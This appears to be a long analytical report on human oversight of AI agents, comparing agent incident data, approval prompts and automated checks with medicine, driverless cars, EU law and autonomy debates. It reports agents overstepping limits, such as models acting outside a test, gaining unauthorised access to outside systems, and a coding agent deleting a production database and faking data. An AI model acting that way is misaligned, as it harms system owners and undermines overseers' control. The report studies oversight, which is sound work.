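Public databases don't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, holds four reports on the AISI case and 16 on a case in which Claude reportedly compromised a company's systems during another test. These counts reflect publicity more than severity, and they can't give a rate without figures on how much agents are used. Database entries can also contain errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in another incident monitor, refers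 to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back.

Incident counts are weak evidence of whether running agents without permission prompts leads to more harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that in 80 of 290 incident reports (28%), the user had set the agent to run without asking. About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If both figures described the same group of users, turning off the prompts would look barely more dangerous than leaving them on. But the incident reports also cover other agents and may not always mention the user's settings, and sessions without prompts may involve different work, so the true difference could be large in either direction.

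Companies that hold the logs can at least count the cases in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, separate from the AISI case, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity test in which Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth turned out to be in transcripts that this search had missed, so the company widened the search to about 481 million.

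| What happened | Number of cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acted outside AISI's test | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside AISI's test | 1 | 35 runs | 1 in 35 |
| Claude gained unauthorised access, first search | 3 | 141,000 cyber test transcripts with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| Claude gained unauthorised access, wider search | 4 | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
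| The same four incidents | 4 | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rows describe the same four events, but one rate is about 50 times the other. A company that wants to look safe can choose the larger denominator. The most informative denominator would be the number of times an agent had both the means and a reason to do the harm, which is much closer to AISI's 43 runs than to 481 million transcripts. Since people weren't approving actions in these tests, none of the rates can show what approval would have changed.

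### A trial that would settle the question

Experiments have answered parts of the question. The Trajectory Labs tests of Codex are good evidence that an automated check protects against hidden instructions better than no check, but no people took part. Yan's participants stopped much of the overreach that would otherwise have gone ahead, but the assistant was simulated. Medical researchers have run randomized trials of human supervision with AI that reads scans, but nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to supervise agents more or less closely in their real work and then measured the harm.

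Such a trial could start with people who currently approve actions by hand. One group would continue to do so, a second would switch to an automated check, and a third would use the check but still approve irreversible actions by hand. Removing all supervision would be harder to justify, because some participants would have to switch off a protection. The researchers could avoid this by recruiting people who already run agents without any checks and giving a random half of them an automated check.

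Randomising people would be better than randomising sessions, because someone who alternates between modes may carry habits from one to the other, such as clicking faster after a day without prompts. Everyone would keep their assigned mode for several months, long enough for fatigue to set in and for slow discoveries like the police tip to occur.

The main outcome would be serious harm that the user had not asked for, counted across all sessions, not only flagged ones. The researchers should report it per completed task and in total, in case people who see fewer prompts start more tasks. Graders shouldn't know which group a session came from, so the researchers would first have to remove the prompts and any messages about blocked actions from the transcripts.

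Serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large. If serious harm occurs in 1 session in 1,000 under manual approval, the researchers would need about 47,000 sessions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 1 in 2,000. One person's sessions resemble each other, which raises the number of sessions needed. With 100 sessions per person and a correlation of 0.01 between them, each group would need about 94,000 sessions from 940 people. A trial of this size is feasible for a company that has already analysed 500,000 sessions for a single report.

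People couldn't read that many transcripts, but an automated judge could screen them. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, people would have to read about 1,000 flagged sessions per group, roughly 90 of which would contain real harm. The researchers could measure how much the judge missed by adding transcripts with known harm and counting how many it flagged. They would need to do this separately for each group, in case the judge misses the same things as the automated check.

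Anthropic may already have the data for a simpler approximation. When auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August, enterprise accounts at first kept the old setting. Suppose that serious harm fell from 10 to 7 cases per 10,000 sessions on the plans that switched, and from 10 to 9 on the others. Better models and other changes in those weeks would presumably explain a fall of one case on both kinds of plan, so the new default may have prevented the other two on the plans that switched. This estimate assumes that harm would otherwise have changed equally on both, which is doubtful because large organisations use agents differently. Anthropic also shows some users with a different default a one-time message asking whether they want to switch to auto mode. If it chose at random who saw that message first, it could compare the two groups without that assumption.

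## What happened when medicine and driving reduced human supervision?

Swedish researchers have tested human supervision in a randomised trial with radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Neither driverless cars nor software agents have had such a trial yet. Driverless cars can be compared against police crash records, but software agents have no equivalent records.

### One radiologist instead of two

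European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University. Its researchers led the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their scans, to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a system scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. They could see the score and, on scans that scored 8 or more, could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking without them. If the AI failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it as usual.

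*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, covers the first 80,033 women and breaks down the AI group by score.

| AI risk score | Radiologists per scan | Share of scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 76% | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 16% | 30 | 212 |
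| 10 | Two | 7% | 208 | 14 |

Two radiologists read only 7% of the scans, but those contained 85% of the cancers found. At 50 scans an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would need about 100 hours to find one cancer among the scans that scored 1 to 7. Leaving them to the AI would have saved about 30,000 of the remaining 46,000 readings, but radiologists would not have found the six cancers in those scans. The researchers chose to have at least one radiologist read every scan.

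*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all the women. The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms barely changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without it. An earlier meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite estimated that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, so dropping most second readings without adding AI would probably have meant missing about 20 more cancers. The AI more than offset that loss, though the trial can't separate the effect of its scores from that of its marks.

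The number of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, is a better test than the number of cancers found. Interval cancers include those the radiologists missed, while some of the cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the figures from the trial's final paper, published in *The Lancet* in 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cases. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. The trial didn't prove that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

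A single reader who sees a low score might look less carefully, a form of automation bias. In a small experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British readers looked at scans chosen to include many AI errors. For the cases the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without its prompts and 39% with them. The interval cancers in MASAI suggest that any such loss there was no larger than the gains from AI. Lång and colleagues warn that the loss could grow as radiologists come to trust the system.

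The radiologists were willing to overrule the AI. It flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and they were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the safety analysis, they called back only 189 of the 490 women flagged, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Their job is very different from that of people who approve 97% of an agent's requests, because a radiologist can check a marked spot directly in the image and has the training to reject it.

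### Driverless cars

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars had driven about 271 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be as low as 85%. For crashes that set off an airbag, which are more common, Waymo's figures imply about 78 instead of 435.

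In Waymo's peer-reviewed crash study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted every crash in the comparison, whoever was at fault. They based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and official mileage figures, matched to the types of vehicle and road Waymo uses and the places where it operates.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also found an advantage for Waymo, but a smaller one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles in the study and human drivers had 4.06, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco.

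Critics object that Waymo's cars and human drivers don't drive in the same conditions. Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so their record is little evidence of how they would handle a snowy country road. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, notes that crash data for human drivers are easy to get, while the same data for autonomous cars are much harder to sort through. The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

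These objections could explain much of a 35% difference, but probably not a 95% one. The more important limit is that the comparison is between two kinds of driver, not between Waymo's cars with and without a person ready to take over, so it can't show what effect removing that person had.

Waymo's cars also still get human help. According to Waymo, a car that can't interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, can send a question to remote staff, who see what its cameras see. They answer or suggest a path, but the car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion. The crash record therefore reflects the cars and the remote staff together. Nobody has to watch each car and be ready to brake, because the car makes split-second decisions itself. Since the car starts the escalation, this arrangement works only if it recognizes when it needs help and can wait safely for an answer.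 Coding agents can usually wait, but in HiL-Bench they often failed to recognize when they needed to ask.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report gives the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a personal phone. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

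The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. When it recognised the emergency, with just over a second left, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried about false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The design relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies, but the driver looked up only about a second before the impact.

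The NTSB also blamed Uber's management. A few months earlier, the company had gone from two people in each car to one. It had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had no adequate measures against the complacency that automation encourages.

The Uber car nominally had more supervision than a Waymo taxi because a person sat in it with full control, but that person had to notice a very rare failure within seconds and without any prompt. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests sent by the car's software. A user who watches an agent's commands scroll past, ready to press stop, is much closer to the Uber safety driver than to Waymo's remote staff.

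This crash is useful to study because an independent body with legal powers reconstructed the failure second by second. For the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, the public has had to rely mostly on press reports and accounts by the organisations involved. However, a single crash does not show how often safety drivers fail.

### Does skill fade when AI helps?

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on whether working with AI makes people perform worse without it. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen as they work. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

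In a 2025 paper, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced the AI in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. They compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, although each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

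The study did not randomise doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed over those months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for specialists, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear how the centres chose all the patients they examined without AI. The two groups of patients differed somewhat. The later group had more men, but men tend to have more adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the kind that matters most, per examination as before.

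*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill after doctors used AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three with the lowest rates at the start had done few of the final examinations.

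The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on it, since it didn't improve their detection rate. The trial was too small to settle the matter, as its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

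If the loss is real but temporary, that is little comfort to people who supervise agents. A person who reviews only the few actions that an automated check refers to them is in the position of the Polish doctors, not the Norwegian ones.

### What agents lack

Breast screening and Waymo's taxis each had a narrow task, measured outcomes, a way to send hard cases to people, and a gradual rollout. General-purpose agents do many kinds of tasks and have hardly any outcome data. They have only a partial way to send hard cases to people, and their rollout has been only partly gradual.

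Sánchez finds that AI helped doctors with bounded tasks, such as deciding from a scan whether to call a woman back, but not in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesises that a doctor can quickly check a spot the AI has marked on a scan, but checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. The supervisor of an agent that might edit a file, email a customer and change a database in the same hour mostly does the second kind of checking.

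Matching MASAI participants to a cancer registry eventually revealed the cancers that radiologists had missed. Without such data, a bad system can stay in use for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to notice how often the model was wrong. There is no comparable registry of the code branches that AI agents wrongly delete or the data they leak.

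Agent systems do route actions by risk, and on Anthropic's figures the first stage of auto mode's classifier seems to do this as well as MASAI's AI. But those figures cover only overeager actions that someone had noticed, and a check can get better at catching the errors people notice without getting better at catching the ones they miss. There is evidence of this in mammography. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version of the AI used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45%.

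MASAI started gradually and had a rule for stopping. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have halted the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000. Throughout the trial, they tracked how many women were called back, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Waymo tested with safety drivers for years before removing them, then expanded from one area to others. Anthropic's auto mode went from launch to default in about five months. Anthropic switched some plans before others, but it doesn't appear to have published a rate of harm at which it would have reversed the change.

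Agents also face a difficulty that breast screening doesn't, because a mammogram never contains instructions written by an attacker.

A company can recreate some of these conditions by giving an agent a smaller job. If an agent only deletes old branches, and the server keeps deleted branches for a month, the company can count how many its programmers restore. It could start with one team, have a person confirm every deletion on the server, and decide in advance how many restored branches would be too many.

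## What human oversight does the law require?

The European Union has some of the most detailed binding rules on human oversight, but no general rule there requires a person to approve each action an agent takes. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee certain high-risk systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. Neither law specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch.

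### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight, covers only high-risk systems. Some are products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of such products. The rest have specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

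The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the provider must make it possible for overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
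- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A person on the loop can satisfy Article 14 because it doesn't require approval before each action. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

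Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and their errors were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a lookalike who fools one person will often fool the other. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

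None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for the eight areas on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed it. The National Law Review identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

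### How far Article 14 covers agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions are broad enough to include them, but describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends. An agent that screens job applicants is generally high-risk, while a coding agent normally isn't, even if it can delete a company's database.

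Agents sold for almost any kind of work are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a system presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Many general-purpose assistants could therefore fall under Article 14 from December 2027. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

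The European Commission also says that a provider can't avoid high-risk status just by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Dividing the work among several agents and having each assessed separately doesn't avoid it either. If one agent reads applications, a second scores them and a third drafts the rejections, the three count as a single system. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can still qualify for an exemption, unless the system profiles people.

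Article 14 is hard to apply even to the agents it covers. The provider has to identify suitable oversight measures before the agent goes on sale, but customers later choose many of its tasks and tools. An overseer can't disregard an email that the agent has already sent the way they could disregard a credit score. And stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent finish.

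The Act also classifies systems by area of use, but much of the danger from agents comes from the effects of particular actions. Article 14 probably would not have covered the Replit deletion or the false police tip, even if it had been in force where they happened, because neither agent was meant for a high-risk use.

Other rules already apply to some agents. Since August 2026, providers have had to design agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also manage risks from autonomous use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists further obligations under cybersecurity, data-sharing and product liability laws.

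### Decisions about people under the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An agent that rejects tenants or closes bank accounts may be making this kind of decision, but one that deletes old code branches isn't.

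The GDPR makes exceptions that allow a decision with no human in the loop if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention afterwards, give their side and contest the result.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but it cited trade secrecy and disclosed only the broad method. It also said that its customers made the decisions. If that was right, SCHUFA had made no decision that Article 22 could apply to.

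The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected this defence. The German court had found that a low score from SCHUFA led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the lender drew "strongly" on the score, the Court of Justice held that calculating it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the result, and the bank generally couldn't have explained it because it wouldn't have known how the score was calculated. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

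The Court's reasoning matters for agents that prepare decisions for people to sign. Suppose a recruitment agent scores 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications. The manager formally makes the appointment, but the agent's score decided the outcome for the other 480, so Article 22 probably applies to them. The ruling's reach is less clear when the manager looks at every application but usually agrees with the agent. The Court didn't say what rate of agreement would be too high.

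Article 22 may still change. An early draft from the member states dropped a European Commission proposal to weaken it, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the wider package. That position still had to go into negotiations over the final law, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

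### Real and nominal review

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are *solely* automated, which gives companies an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. EU guidelines from 2018 try to prevent this by requiring oversight that is more than "a token gesture", from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD).

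The AEPD makes this more practical by asking whether the reviewer can change the outcome, understands both the subject and the system, is free from pressure to agree, and has the means to do the job. A prison officer who must pass on an algorithm's prediction that an inmate will reoffend can't change the outcome. A reviewer whose employer limits how many decisions they may dispute isn't independent. Someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a working day would need to read about 21 pages a minute, so they can't review them properly, however well qualified they are.

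These criteria are useful because an employer can check most of them before any harm occurs. They can rule out sham oversight, but a reviewer who meets all of them may still miss most errors. A high approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer catches errors either, but planting some wrong recommendations would help test this. The AEPD calls for continuous review of how diligently people do this work, but doesn't prescribe such a test.

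### Green's objection

Ben Green, a legal scholar and computer scientist, thinks rules like these rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a human have discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input, for instance from people who understand the system and resist automation bias. The GDPR mostly follows the first approach, and Article 14 combines the other two.

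Green argues that people mostly can't do what any of these policies expect. A superficial human role is enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions. People with discretion often defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and explanations and training haven't reliably fixed this. The policies also do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch its errors, and by moving responsibility from the agency that bought the system to the employee who uses it.

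Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It couldn't cite the presence of people as a safeguard without showing that they catch errors. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

The survey was about government algorithms, most of which produce a prediction for an official to consider. The argument about human ability applies at least as well to agents, since Anthropic's testers stopped so few dangerous commands. Public approval makes less sense for a company whose programmers want to use a coding agent, but the company could still test its reviewers before relying on them.

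Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), identify several roles for a human besides catching errors, including giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, and making someone accountable. They want lawmakers to say which of these roles a human is supposed to fill. A reviewer who rarely finds mistakes may still be a valuable point of contact for someone whose benefits have stopped.

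Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is less vulnerable to Green's objection than routine monitoring is. A person who appeals against a refused loan draws attention to one case, so the reviewer doesn't have to stay alert through hundreds of correct decisions. The person may also bring facts the system never had, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. But an appeal works only if the person knows about the decision and someone can still reverse it. It offers little protection against leaked data, and none to a colleague who doesn't know an agent deleted their work.

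Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that it supplements other requirements, such as accuracy and risk management, and is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those are met. Formally, a provider can't use a human overseer to excuse a bad system. Green worries that providers will do so in practice because an overseer costs much less than a better system. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

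### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible person gives that person a reason to be careful, but it can also give others someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and its makers. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

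One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. They made serious errors, and public accounts focused more on those errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits the same pattern. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The crash investigators blamed both the driver and Uber's management.

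Approval prompts could easily create the same problem for users of agents. If someone approves "python3 setup.py" and the script deletes a database, the log records the approval, but not that the prompt hid the script's contents or that it was the fiftieth prompt that day. A fairer inquiry would examine what the user could have known and changed at that moment, much as the AEPD does for reviewers, and who decided what the prompt would show.

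Liability law can move some of the cost back to the maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It covers lost data only if the data isn't used professionally, so it wouldn't help a company whose agent deleted its code.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA published in January 2026, deals with agents more directly than EU law does. It recommends that companies first limit an agent's tools and permissions, then decide which actions need human approval. This avoids the problem with the AI Act's categories, because a coding agent that can delete a live database needs human approval before it does so, whatever industry it works in.

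IMDA also warns that automation bias may get worse as people come to trust an agent. It recommends training overseers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works. This is closer to Green's position than Article 14 is, but the framework is voluntary, and the audits happen during use, while Green wants proof beforehand. IMDA also wants companies to divide responsibilities clearly among developers, suppliers and users, which could make a moral crumple zone less likely.

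### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have argued for more than ten years about how much human control over weapons international law should require. On 21 November 2026, the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states will wait until the draft is complete to decide whether the instrument will be binding.

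The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Most participating governments said the laws of war were not designed for targeting decisions by machines.

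The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. A voluntary text could still shape how armies design and buy weapons, but a state could ignore it without breaking a treaty. A binding text would apply only to the states that joined it.

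The content of the rules may matter as much as their legal force. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If the chance to veto an attack counts as intervention, a weapon whose operator has half a second to react could fall outside the rules. The drafters will have to decide whether control requires enough time and information to make a judgement. The AEPD faces the same problem with people who review 100 reports a day.

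### Presence, power to intervene and proof

The texts differ most in whether anyone has to show that the oversight works.

| Text | What it asks of people | Evidence that oversight works | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must be effective, but Article 14 sets no catch rate | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest |
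| GDPR, Article 22 | A real human role in significant decisions, or human review on request in some exceptions | Regulators look at authority, competence and influence on the result | Binding now |
| Singapore's framework | Approval at checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Companies should audit oversight regularly | Voluntary |
| Green's proposal | Whatever role the institution can justify | Required before the system is used | None |
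| UN weapons instrument | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Undecided |

How strict Article 14 is in practice will depend largely on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist could cover whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have been trained. In an experiment, testers could plant errors and count how many the overseers catch.

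In Anthropic's tester experiment, a person was present and could refuse every command, so the approval prompt would pass a test of presence and probably a simple checklist for the power to intervene. But a test of effect would have shown that the testers let 86% of the dangerous commands through.

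## When should an agent be given more freedom, and when less?

None of these laws specifies when a company may stop reviewing an agent's actions or when it must resume. Researchers and developers disagree about this. Some think people already restrict agents more than necessary, some would give agents more freedom only after a good record, and others think no record could justify full autonomy.

### Three views on autonomy

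Anthropic takes the first view, which it calls the "deployment overhang". It cites the falling number of interventions by its staff and the growing length of the longest stretches of work in Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't fully explain the rise, and that existing models could already handle more independence than people gave them.

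Longer turns show that some users gave the agent more freedom, but the analysis didn't measure harm in those turns, so it can't show whether the agent used that freedom well. The figure also fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests may be due to new users and a return from hobby projects to office work. Anthropic also says that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and compare code before they release it. The case for an overhang is therefore much stronger for programming than for law or medicine, where checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

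Anthropic also thinks it is too early to require a person to approve every action, and the poor catch rates of human reviewers support that view. It would rather ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. But the safety driver in Tempe was in that position and did not intervene in time, so there should also be some evidence that people actually do monitor and intervene.

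The 2026 Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes the second view. Under its tenth principle for managing agents, companies may relax approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated its reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should use performance data to decide when to relax them, instead of fixing the level of autonomy once. The principle doesn't specify how much data is enough, and practice has differed from it. Auto mode became a default setting based on Anthropic's own tests, so a new user's agent starts with more freedom before it has shown that it is reliable on that user's systems.

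The strictest view is that developers shouldn't build some agents at all. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue this about agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, which they define as fully autonomous and place at the highest of five levels. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At the levels in between, it chooses paths, then tools, and finally whole sequences of steps. They assess how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and find that many risks grow with each level, as do some benefits, such as how much an agent can help. At the four lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders, whereas an agent that writes its own code may find a way to make contact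 that nobody foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit of full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control. Supporters of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) reply that it would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even then.

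The paper's analysis is conceptual and gives no figures on how often agents cause harm. Its definition of full autonomy is also hard to apply. Coding agents rank at the top of its scale because they write and run new code, but an agent in a sandbox can't go beyond its predefined constraints, so it doesn't meet the written definition. Read this way, the paper is mainly an argument for limits that the agent can't remove, and it leaves room for unsupervised work within them.

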